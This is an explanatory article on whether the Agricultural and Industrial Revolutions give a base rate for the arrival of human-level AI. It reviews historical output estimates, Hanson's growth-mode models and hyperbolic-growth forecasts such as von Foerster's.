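# The Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions as a base rate for the arrival of human-level AI

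## The two revolutions and the idea of a base rate

Human life and economic growth changed pace most clearly during the Agricultural Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. In the Agricultural Revolution, from about 10,000 BC, hunter-gatherers began to grow crops and keep animals. In the Industrial Revolution, which began in Britain in the later 18th century, coal and steam power made mechanised manufacture possible. Some forecasters treat the two revolutions as a class of events to which human-level artificial intelligence (AI) might belong, and use the historical record to estimate how often such events occur.

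### What the revolutions changed

Farming turned scattered foragers into large settled societies. Industry brought factories, much faster population growth and, in time, rising living standards. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, rank these two changes above every other technological upheaval and call them production revolutions. Electricity and the internal combustion engine greatly altered daily life, but in their view neither changed the nature of civilisation as farming did, or changed measures of human well-being as much as industry did. They date Britain's Industrial Revolution from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century, but also use the name for the self-sustaining growth that has continued since.

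The change is easiest to see in population. About 4 million people were alive 12,000 years ago, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). From then until 1700, population grew by an average of 0.04% a year. It reached 1 billion around 1800 and is now about 8 billion. Newberry (2023) compared six datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and gives typical yearly growth of roughly zero for foragers, 0.1% for farmers and 1% since industrialization. The figure for farmers can't be an average over the whole farming era, because at 0.1% a year population would have multiplied more than a hundred-thousandfold by 1800, and it multiplied only about 250 times.

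### Output and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the market value of everything the world produces in a year. Economists value it in constant prices to compare distant years. The long historical series mostly use 1990 "international dollars", which also adjust for price differences between countries.

A quantity that rises by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, and it takes the same time to double whatever its size. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 3% a year, that is 0.6931 / 0.02956, or about 23.4 years. At 0.04% a year, it is about 1,730 years.

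Nobody measured world output before modern times, so economic historians reconstruct it. Much of the later work draws on *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998), which starts from existing population estimates. De Long found that between the early 19th century and the Second World War, population grew faster when income per head was higher. An extra percentage point of population growth went with about $1,165 more income per head. He used this relation to infer income per head in earlier ages from population growth, then multiplied by population to get total output. The table splits his series at the two revolutions. The growth rates and doubling times are averages calculated from his figures.

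| Period | World population | World output (1990 dollars) | Output growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 1 million to 4 million | 0.34 billion to 1.38 billion | 0.0005% | about 140,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to 1750 | 4 million to 720 million | 1.38 billion to 477 billion | 0.05% | about 1,400 years |
| 1750 to 2000 | 720 million to 6.3 billion | 477 billion to 38,282 billion | 1.8% | about 40 years |

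Growth varied widely around these averages. In De Long's series, output rose by less than half between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC, then about 36-fold over the next five thousand years. In the second half of the 20th century it grew by 4% a year, more than twice the average since 1750. The figures therefore give no obvious single date for either revolution, and anyone measuring the growth between them has to choose a date for each.

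De Long prefers another version of the series, which adds a fourfold rise in output per head since 1800 to allow for goods that did not exist then, though he admits the factor is somewhat arbitrary. The table uses the series without this adjustment, which is the version Newberry prefers. The adjustment would add two doublings to the industrial era and none to the earlier ones.

Output per person followed a different pattern from total output. On the same figures, it was $344 in 10,000 BC, $662 in 1750 and $6,103 in 2000, and Newberry concludes that it went through only one important transition, the industrial one. The economist Robin Hanson gives the usual explanation in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which is that for most of history new productive abilities mainly resulted in larger populations. Better techniques fed more people, and the population grew until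 each person was again living near subsistence. So the Agricultural Revolution shows up in total output almost entirely because there were more people.

All the ancient numbers are rough. De Long remarks that the population estimates are close together but that this doesn't make them correct. Newberry attributes much of the agreement to authors adjusting one another's figures, and notes that one widely used atlas based its estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on the density of present-day gorillas. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman fitted a statistical model to the whole record and gave less weight to the older data. He used error ranges of ±1% for the year 2000, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

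This probably doesn't change the broad shape. In *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky considers it undisputed that the modern phase is much shorter than the earlier ones and has had dramatically faster growth. Whether growth jumped at each revolution or sped up gradually is still debated.

### Forecasting from similar cases

Suppose a household wants to know how likely its boiler is to break down this winter. It could inspect the pump and valves. This is the inside view, which forecasts from the details of the case at hand. It could also ask the neighbours. If twenty houses on the street have the same model and had ten breakdowns between them over five winters, that is ten breakdowns in a hundred boiler-winters, or 10% a winter. This is the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases. The neighbours' boilers are the reference class, the set of past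 cases judged similar enough to forecast from. The 10% is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in that class per unit counted. The household chooses both the class and the unit, and it might get quite a different answer if it asked about all boilers of the same age or counted by the month.

The terms come from research on judgment. Roodman cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that adding outside views to inside ones makes forecasts more accurate, and notes that the idea has since spread to project management and the prediction of current affairs. Those fields have plenty of past cases to draw on, unlike long-run economic history. Roodman argues only that the friction between the two views can be useful, not that the outside view should override the inside one.

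His own subject illustrates this. An economist taking the inside view of world growth this century would observe that population growth is slowing, that income per head in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820, and that fast growth elsewhere looks like catching up. The economist would naturally conclude that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Someone taking the outside view would observe that growth has accelerated markedly at least twice in ten thousand years, and that hardly anyone saw either acceleration coming.

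### The question about AI

Human-level AI means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Writers also call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though the definitions differ slightly. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, uses AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) and adds the condition that the system should cost no more than a human doing the same task.

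Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI", which covers only AI that brings about a change roughly as important as farming or industry did, or a bigger one. Transformative AI therefore belongs in the same class as the two revolutions by definition, whereas including human-level AI in that class requires an argument.

The forecasting question is how likely human-level AI is to arrive in a given period, judging only by how often changes on the scale of the two revolutions have happened. This deliberately leaves out how AI systems work and how fast they are improving. The answer is a starting estimate, which evidence about those things can then raise or lower.

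### Why calendar years fail

The obvious way to estimate the base rate is to divide the number of revolutions by the number of years, but the result depends heavily on where the count begins. *Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years, and two revolutions in that time make one per 150,000 years, or a chance of less than 0.07% per century. About 96% of those years came before farming, so this estimate almost entirely reflects foraging societies. Beginning with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, gives 0.01% per century, while beginning in 10,000 BC gives 1.7%, more than a hundred times as much. Neither of these calculations uses any information about the modern economy.

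The method would have done badly in the past, too. A forecaster using it in 1700 would have counted one revolution in nearly 300,000 years and put the chance of another within the century at about 0.03%.

The household would make the same mistake if it averaged breakdowns over every month of the year and used that rate for January, because a boiler that is switched off for the summer has little chance to fail. If revolutions come from growth and invention, a rate per calendar year has a similar problem, because far more of both happens in a modern year than in an earlier one. By the averages in the table, one year of 3% growth contains as much proportional growth as about six thousand years before farming.

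Humanity waited about 288,000 years for farming and then less than 12,000 for industry, so the second wait was about 4% as long as the first. If the chance of a revolution were the same every year, the probability that the second wait is at most a fraction r of the first would be r/(1 + r), or about 4% here. Two waits are too few to settle much, but they fit poorly with a constant yearly chance.

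Davidson ran into the same problem with a different method, which treats each year without AGI as a failed trial that lowers the estimated chance of success in the next. Most of his calculations begin in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have started. But one could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since society began, and start in 5000 BC. If every year since then counts equally, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 0.2%. Nearly 7,000 failures outweigh the starting assumption, so the result is almost the same whether one initially gave a single year's effort a 1 in 50 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of success.

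Davidson considers this result misleading because technology progresses much faster now than in ancient times. He therefore tries giving ancient years less weight in three ways: by world population, by the percentage growth of GWP, and by the growth of French output per head, a proxy for frontier technology. He scales each so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 counts as one trial. The period from 5000 BC to 1956 then counts as 168, 220 or 139 trials, respectively. With an initial chance of 1 in 100 and weighting by economic growth, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 0.22% to 4.0%. This is still below the 8.9% he gets by starting in 1956, because the earlier years retain some weight.

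A simpler way to weight years by growth is to count economic doublings, the periods in which GWP doubles. Before farming, a doubling took about 140,000 years on average. The most recent one that Roodman records took from 2000 to 2019. Counting in doublings weights each era by how much the economy grew in it, so the long foraging era no longer dominates.

A forecast of human-level AI based on such a count makes three separate claims: that transitions like the two revolutions recur at a measurable rate, that output is the right unit for measuring that rate, and that human-level AI would be a transition of the same kind. The claim about output is easiest to believe if economic growth helped bring about the revolutions. A reader who doubts only that AI belongs in this class still has a forecast of a third revolution, though that revolution might have nothing to do with AI. Rejecting output as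 the unit leaves even a reader who is sure that AI belongs without an estimate until they find a better unit.

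## Hanson's sequence of growth modes

If economic doublings are the right unit, it matters whether the two revolutions came after similar numbers of them. Robin Hanson looked for such a pattern in a paper he wrote in September 1998 and revised several times in 2000. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at a roughly constant exponential rate. Each mode ends when a much faster one takes over. Roodman wrote for Open Philanthropy that Hanson was the first to study economic output, rather than population, over a million years or so. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, calls the paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether the world could move to a still faster mode.

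### The output series

Hanson started from De Long's preferred output estimates. He replaced the population figures for dates before 10,000 BC, which he considered forty-year-old speculation from a single source, with two newer estimates. Genetic evidence suggested about 10,000 people around two million BC. The other estimate was about half a million people between one million and 500,000 BC, which Hanson entered as a single point at 750,000 BC. His series has 54 points and measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence level.

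The hunting mode therefore depends almost entirely on two points plus the figure of about four million people alive in 10,000 BC. The researchers who supplied the oldest figure claimed only that they could not reject exponential growth over the period. Three numbers that fit a smooth line are weak evidence that foraging societies grew at a steady rate.

Hanson also used the fossil record to add an earlier mode to compare with hunting. Since animals became common about 550 million years ago, the mass of the largest animal has doubled roughly every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size every 50 million. Together these rates make the largest brain double about every 34 million years, or 16 times over the whole period. He counts this as the mode before hunting because an economy of human-like creatures seems not to have been possible until a land animal had hands and a large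 enough brain. He concedes that brain growth isn't directly comparable with growth in output, but including it has a large effect on some of his forecasts.

### Adding up four exponentials

His simpler model adds four terms, each with its own fixed doubling time:

Y(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + A₄·2^(t/T₄)

Y is world output in year t, each T is a doubling time, and each A sets the size of its term. A fast-growing term can start so small that it makes no visible difference for a very long time, but once it overtakes the others, it determines how fast the whole economy grows. Hanson chose the values that minimised the squared errors in the logarithm of output, so that a 10% miss counts the same in 5000 BC as in 1990. The average error was 1.8%, against 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, in which growth accelerates continuously.

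In the table, the speed-up is the previous mode's doubling time divided by the mode's own. Hanson gives it in powers of two.

| Mode in the sum of exponentials | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 270 times | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 times | 3.2 |
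| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 times | more than 6.3 |

Hanson could find no natural interpretation for the unnamed mode, but a fit with only three terms was visibly much worse. He suspected it appeared only because growth sped up more slowly after 1700 than a simple sum of the farming and industry modes allows.

The terms in the formula describe the shape of the growth curve reasonably well, but they can't all be sectors of the economy that have existed since the Stone Age. Roodman points out that every term is present from the beginning, which implies that the growth behind each revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago and only took different lengths of time to become visible. But the industrial term halves every 15 years going backwards, so even if it was worth the subsistence income of four billion people in 1903, it would have been worth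 less than one person's income by about 1420.

### Sharp and gradual transitions

To do without the unnamed mode, Hanson replaced addition with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula. Economists normally use this to describe how easily one input to production can stand in for another. He used it to combine an old growth mode, x, with a new one, y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When the power a is 1, the formula adds x and y. When a is very large, C nearly equals the larger of x and y, so the economy switches abruptly to the new mode. To include three modes, Hanson combined hunting with farming and then combined the result with industry, using a separate power each time.

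The effect of a is easier to see in the growth rate. Differentiating the formula gives

growth of C = s × (growth of y) + (1 − s) × (growth of x), where s = y^a / (x^a + y^a)

The weight s rises from near 0 to near 1 as the new mode overtakes the old, and equals one half when they are the same size. When a is large, s is close to 1 even if y is only slightly larger than x. When a is close to 0, s stays near one half even if y is many times larger than x, so the economy spends a long time growing at a rate between those of the two modes.

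Hanson's fit from May 2000 has these values:

| Mode in the CES model | Doubling time | Dominant from | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output | CES power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150 times | 8.9 | none |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

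With these numbers, the middle part of the farming transition, in which s goes from 10% to 90%, takes about 2,400 years, or less than three doubling times at the farming rate. The same part of the industrial transition takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or 68 doubling times at the full industrial rate. So the industrial transition is shorter in years but much more gradual relative to the growth it leads to.

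Hanson's explanation is that farming mostly replaced hunting, because the two competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology often improved farming. This is plausible for farming and industry in the everyday sense, but it is hard to reconcile with the date of 2020, a problem Hanson recognised. Industry had clearly overtaken agriculture in the world economy long before then, so much of the modern non-farm economy would have to belong to the "old" mode.

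Hanson looked for an alternative in the growth of science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. He suggested that the new mode may be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, and the old one the slower spread of seeds and tools from place to place. He considered this only weak evidence because it is a rough match between a few growth rates.

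The late date may also arise because industrialisation began in Britain and took two centuries to spread. Many sharp national transitions at different times would look like one gradual transition in a world total. In that case, the power of 0.094 reflects industrialisation's geographic spread more than how farming and industry interact.

The doubling time of 6.3 years also drew an objection. When Hanson (2000) announced a revision of the paper to a mailing list, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hal Finney (2000) replied that he doubted industry could sustain such a pace. The American stock market had taken 15 to 20 years to double for much of the century. Hanson (2000) answered that growth in the middle of a transition is only half of what it will be at the end, so a world doubling time of 15 years over the previous half century was consistent with the model. That's correct, but it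 makes 6.3 years an extrapolation, because world output has never doubled that fast in any period in his series.

The CES model has the same number of free parameters as the sum of four exponentials. Its average error is 1.7%, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller than that of the exponential model, a difference Hanson calls modest. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, doesn't systematically address how to measure quality of fit. The 8.5% improvement is therefore a weak reason to prefer the CES model, especially when the ancient data are so uncertain.

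### From past modes to the next one

Hanson's forecast needs an assumption about what past and future modes have in common. He treats two quantities as random draws from distributions that don't change over time: the number of doublings of output in each mode, and the factor by which growth speeds up between modes. The past values then serve as samples of what the next ones might be. (He also discusses the possibility that a larger economy has more chances of finding a new mode, which would give some reason to expect the number of doublings to be similar.)

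Dividing industry's doubling time by the speedup at each earlier transition gives an estimate of the next mode's doubling time. In the CES model, industry doubles every 6.3 years, or about 2,300 days. Hunting grew about 150 times faster than animal brains, farming about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. These factors give doubling times of roughly 15, 9 and 16 days for the next mode. Hanson reports 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, and calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate."

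This estimate is probably less precise than it looks. It comes from three ratios, one of which compares brain size with output, and it depends on the 6.3-year doubling time, which nobody has observed. If industrial growth has already reached full speed, with a doubling time of 15 years, it is only about 60 times as fast as growth under farming, and the same calculation gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson's other model, the sum of four exponentials, gives a still wider range: 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, because two of its four speed-ups are small.

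To date the next transition, Hanson compares output at the end of each mode with what the earlier modes alone would have produced, and expresses the ratio in doublings. He then estimates when industry will have added as many doublings as a past mode did. In the CES model, industry had already added 9.2 doublings by the end of the data, more than hunting's 8.9 or farming's 7.6. The next mode should therefore have arrived in 1996 going by hunting, or in 1976 going by farming.

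It had not, and both dates had passed when he wrote. Hanson offers two ways to get a later date. The first uses the 16 doublings of animal brains as the sample, which gives 2072. The second counts only the doublings a mode goes through while it is dominant. Industry becomes dominant in 2020 in this model, so 7.6 further doublings at 6.3 years each would take it to about 2068. Hanson gives 2067.

| Model and assumption | Dates based on past economic modes | Date based on animal brains |
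|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials, doublings of output | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, doublings of output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, doublings while the mode is dominant | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

The dates span two centuries. Hanson concluded from them that a very dramatic change was likely within the next century, but the CES dates fall in the future only if the count includes animal brains or starts from a crossover that had not yet happened. Both choices are defensible, but it is less clear that he would have made them if the simplest count had given a date like 2040.

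The count also depends on De Long's somewhat arbitrary fourfold adjustment for new goods, which is included in the series Hanson used and accounts for two of industry's 9.2 doublings. That total is higher than for either earlier mode. Without the adjustment it would be about 7.2, slightly fewer than in farming, and the simplest count would no longer have made the next mode overdue by 2000. This correction is rough, because refitting the model would change the other parameters as well.

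Hanson uses the lengths of past growth modes to estimate how long the industrial one will last, so the next transition becomes due once industry has gone through a similar amount of growth. An ordinary base rate would instead give every doubling the same chance of a transition, about one in eight, because hunting and farming together lasted 16.5 doublings and each ended in a transition. A long wait would then not make a transition any more likely in the next doubling.

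Hanson's forecasts changed as he revised the work. In June 1998, he wrote in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) that the economy might change modes within about 50 years, with a new doubling time of between one month and four years. By May 2000, he had shortened the doubling time to weeks. He replaced that version with a substantially newer one in October 2000. In a copy dated December, he kept both models and the contrast between a sharp farming transition and a smoother industrial one, and said that each mode multiplied output by a few hundred. He put the next doubling time in "days, not years", but was more cautious about the whole argument. In May he had found the conclusion of a dramatic change hard to escape, but by the end of the year he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" it.

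### How quickly growth would change

Hanson also worked out what a new transition would look like to people living through it. He assumed a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, the same power of 0.094 as in the industrial transition, and a first noticeable effect in 2041. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had from two million BC to 2040.

The same power a gives a transition lasting centuries for industry but only a few years here, because the length also depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If the new mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, s would go from 10% to 90% in about three years. People would have very little warning, even though the transition is "gradual" in the model's terms.

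Hanson's later essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to another mailing list, illustrates such a transition year by year. World growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040, and in 2041 it rises by no more than an ordinary fluctuation. It then reaches 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Hanson chose the starting year for illustration. The essay forecasts that a new mode should arise within about seventy years, with a doubling time of seven to sixteen days.

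The seven-day end of this range seems to come from Hanson's first growth mode, the expansion of the universe, in which distances between galaxies double every ten billion years. The size of the largest brains doubled about three hundred times faster, and dividing six years by three hundred gives about seven days. But by Hanson's account the universe has completed barely one doubling, so it doesn't fit the other half of the pattern, in which modes last for similar numbers of doublings. There seems little reason to use its expansion rate to forecast economic growth.

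### Testing the model

Hanson tested both models by refitting them to only the data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions for the 20th century with what happened. Output grew by a factor of 37. The sum of exponentials predicted 35. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22, mainly because the shorter series put the industrial crossover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the eventual doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 from the full series. Hanson concluded that the model's growth rates are more reliable than its dates.

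This test covers growth within a mode that had already begun by 1900, so it doesn't show whether the method can predict the arrival of a new mode, which the forecast requires. Hanson's CES parameters allow a crude test of that. Suppose a forecaster in the farming era knew the doubling times of hunting and farming, and assumed that farming would last as many doublings as hunting had. At 909 years each, 8.9 doublings take about 8,100 years, so industry would become dominant around AD 3230, about 1,200 years later than the 2020 date in Hanson's fit. The forecaster would also have divided 909 years by about 250, the ratio of hunting's doubling time to farming's, and expected industry to double every 3.7 years. That is within a factor of two of the fitted 6.3 years.

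Growth since 2000 allows another check, though this comparison is arithmetic on published figures, not a result that Hanson or Roodman reports. At the crossover, the CES model implies growth halfway between the rates of the two modes. Their doubling times of 909 and 6.3 years correspond to continuous growth rates of 0.08% and 11.0% a year, so growth in 2020 should have been about 5.5%. The model implies growth of about 5.0% in 2000, rising towards that level. GWP actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, a continuous rate of 3.6% a year.

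| Growth of world output, 2000 to 2019 | Factor | Average yearly rate (continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| CES model | about 2.7 | 5.2% |
| Sum of four exponentials | about 2.4 | 4.5% |
| Roodman's GWP series | 2.0 | 3.6% |

Part of the gap may come from differences in how output is measured. De Long's adjustment for new goods adds about 0.7% a year if spread evenly over the two centuries after 1800. Adding the same amount after 2000 would raise the actual rate to about 4.3% and the factor to 2.3. The actual rate would then nearly match the prediction from the sum of exponentials, but the CES model's prediction would still be too high by almost a percentage point a year.

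The CES model also gets the direction of change wrong. Because the industrial transition was only half complete, the CES fit has world growth rising from about 4% in 1965 to 5.5% in 2020. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, published by Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), Davidson saw no sign that growth was speeding up and thought recent data pointed, if anything, to a slowdown. According to a passage quoted on the web page *Hyperbolic growth*, world growth was about 6% in 1965 and about 3.5% more recently, and may already have peaked. Yearly growth fluctuates a lot, which makes a single year a poor starting point, but there was no rise like the one in the CES fit.

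Two decades are a short time in a transition of four centuries, and Hanson noted that the main errors in his original fit were fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. Refitting the model with data to the present would probably move the crossover later again, and might lower industry's final growth rate. That would delay the forecasts that count from the crossover and lengthen the predicted doubling time of the next mode, but it would not rule out a new mode later this century. A two-week doubling time derived from the 6.3-year figure relies on a part of the model that has performed poorly since Hanson published it.

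In a blog post, *Testing My Growth Model* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson later looked for evidence in archaeology. He notes that many people believe in a revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, comparable to farming or industry, which his model does not allow for. He expects growth to have accelerated smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming reached nearly full speed 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He cites finds of stone-pointed spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan full of objects typical of much later sites. Both suggest that farming and modern behaviour developed over a long period.

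This evidence counts against a separate revolution 50,000 years ago. But the post differs from Hanson's 2000 fit, which had a sharp transition to farming and a gradual one to industry. In the post he says the two are similarly smooth. If farming had industry's power of 0.094 instead of the fitted 2.4, the middle part of its transition would take about 60,000 years instead of 2,400. The archaeology seems to support the revised account and weaken the case for the fitted value, though the population data for the period may be too sparse to tell the two apart.

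### What might cause the next mode

The doublings do not identify the cause of a new mode. In May 2000 Hanson mentioned computers as a candidate, since hardware performance had doubled every one to two years for decades. He cited predictions that a desktop computer would match the raw computing power of a human brain in the mid-2020s, and that computers would then substitute for most human labour. He also mentioned advanced nanotechnology as a candidate.

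By his 2004 essay, Hanson had an economic argument that machines that replace workers could cause the next growth mode. He thought space colonisation and new energy sources were unlikely causes, because people spend only a small part of their income on land and energy. About 70% of world income pays for human labour, so anything that makes labour much cheaper could have an enormous effect. So far, machines have mostly helped people do tasks that machines couldn't do alone. This raised the value of labour, and slow population growth continued to limit the economy. Machines that could do almost every task would remove that limit, because factories could build more of them as fast as the economy needed. In simple growth models, output could then double in a month, a week or less.

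Hanson did not expect ordinary AI software to come close to human-level AI soon. At the rate of progress he saw in 2004, he thought it could take centuries. He saw a more promising route in "uploads", computer simulations of individual human brains made from detailed scans, which he thought likely to succeed within about half a century. He also expected wages to fall quickly, leaving people who owned shares in the machines very rich and people with only their labour to sell at risk of starvation.

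His later blog posts keep the time frame but predict somewhat slower growth. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects that within a century or so the economy will shift, in no more than five years, to doubling every month or faster. In a passage on Overcoming Bias, the transition takes up to ten years and the doubling time is about a month. A reader of the testing post objected that "within a century or so" isn't much of a prediction, because most people who heard it would die before they could check it. The reader preferred Hanson's separate model of growth with machine intelligence, in which the doubling time of output falls from 16 years to 18 months. That growth is about ten times faster than today's but much slower than a doubling every two weeks.

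When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he pointed out a conflict with Hanson's earlier essay on fast growth. Hanson had argued there that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies such as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to cause very high growth quickly. Finney wondered how uploads could be an exception. The 2004 essay suggests a partial answer, since a machine that replaces workers removes the need for them, unlike a computer that only helps them. Even so, firms would have to build the machines, reorganise around them and find enough energy and materials within the few years that Hanson's transition allows.

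## Continuous acceleration instead of separate revolutions

Hanson's forecast depends on distinct growth modes with boundaries between them. Other writers think these boundaries are an illusion. In their view, a larger world economy grows faster than a smaller one, so growth has sped up as the economy has expanded, and the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions are two parts of one continuous acceleration. If they are right, there are no separate events to count, and dividing two revolutions by a number of doublings does not give a meaningful base rate.

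### A growth rate that rises with size

One equation describes the simplest version:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is world output or population, dy/dt is how much it grows each year, s sets the overall speed, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, g = s·y^B. When B is 0, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. When B is 1, an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

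Any B above 0 gives hyperbolic growth, in which the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, so the next doubling takes less time. Suppose B is 0.55 and growth starts at 3% a year. The first doubling takes about 19 years and each later one takes 68% as long as the one before, so the next four take about 13, 9, 6 and 4 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 61 years. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, because every doubling takes equally long.

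Calculus gives the total directly. Rearranging the equation as y^(−1−B) dy = s dt and integrating from today's output, y₀, gives

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − B·s·t

Output reaches infinity when the right-hand side falls to zero, which happens at t = 1/(B·s·y₀^B). Since s·y₀^B is today's growth rate,

time left = 1/(B × current growth rate)

For B = 0.55 and 3% growth, the formula gives 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. With B = 1 it gives 33 years, and with B = 0.1 it gives 333. The curve reaches infinity whenever B is above 0, but only a fairly large B makes that happen soon enough to matter to anyone alive now. As a check, AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates from De Long's data that an economy growing at 1% a year has about 200 years left. Its estimates of B run from 0.5 to 0.75, for which the formula gives 200 and 133 years.

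Output can't become infinite, so the period just before the end date is what matters for a forecast. With B at 0.55, growth passes 30% a year, Davidson's threshold for "explosive" growth, about six years before that date. By then the economy is about 66 times as large as it was when it was growing 3% a year.

### Von Foerster's date

In the best-known forecast of this kind, published in 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve with B = 1 to world population since the birth of Jesus and found that it reached infinity in 2026. They gave the day as Friday 13 November. The physicist Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday.

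With B = 1, population equals a constant divided by the number of years left. Yakovenko gives von Foerster's constant as 180 billion person-years. The table compares the resulting curve with the population figures De Long used and, for 2023, with the World Bank's.

| Year | Von Foerster's curve | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 175 million | 265 million |
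| 1500 | 342 million | 425 million |
| 1750 | 650 million | 720 million |
| 1850 | 1.0 billion | 1.2 billion |
| 1950 | 2.3 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 2000 | 6.7 billion | about 6 billion |
| 2023 | 53 billion | 8.06 billion |

Forty years after the forecast, the curve's estimate of world population was only about 10% too high. By 2023 it was more than six times too high, and for early October 2026 the curve predicts about 1.8 trillion people.

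The slowdown appeared much earlier in the growth rate than in total population. On the curve, yearly growth is 1 divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity, which was 1.7% in 1968. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, reports that actual growth peaked that year at 2.1% and has since fallen by half. Population was growing faster than the curve just as its growth began to slow, and the total stayed close to the curve for another three decades. The same could happen with output, so a close match between the curve and current output is weak evidence that growth is still accelerating.

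Later fits to the growth data put the singularity at later dates. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette found that population and output had both grown faster than exponentially, along curves that would become infinite around 2052, give or take ten years. They took this date as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and thought the fall in population growth since about 1970 meant the change had already begun.

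A small change in B moves the end date by a decade, though, and the historical figures are too rough to determine B that precisely. Yakovenko recounts that Johansen and Sornette tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, which correspond to B values of about 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88.

Yakovenko's fit to population from 1700 to 2000 reaches infinity in 2030. Population has been below that curve since 2000, so he adds a term that replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. This forecast looks doubtful because the peak is only 170 million above the 2023 figure, or about two years of growth at 1% a year, so growth would have to stop suddenly. The formula is also symmetrical around 2030, so it puts the peak in that year regardless of the recent data.

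### Why growth might depend on size

Most later writers build on the explanation in Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines two assumptions. The first is that a larger population improves its technology faster, because more people produce more ideas and everyone can use the same idea at once. The second, which Hanson shares, is that technology limited population for most of history.

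Let A be the level of technology and P the population. If each person raises technology by the same small percentage c a year, A grows at the rate c·P. If population grows only when technology does, at k times the rate, P grows at the rate k·c·P. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, which is the earlier equation with B = 1. Kremer found support for this in population figures going back a million years and in a comparison of regions that had no contact with one another. De Long reports that in Kremer's calculations the relationship held until about 1950.

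Kremer's explanation may also explain why growth might have stopped accelerating. The loop works only while extra output leads to extra people, and Roodman notes that over the last century or so women in most of the world have had fewer children as living standards rose. AI Impacts is unsure whether growth depended on the size of the economy or of the population. If it depended on population, a profound slowdown seems likely, because output could not double much faster than every 10 to 20 years without a radical change in fertility.

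Roodman shows how investment could keep the loop going. He imagines an economy where one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output reaches 36. By the same rule, the generation after that raises each input to 42 and output to 1,764. Output therefore grows by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49.

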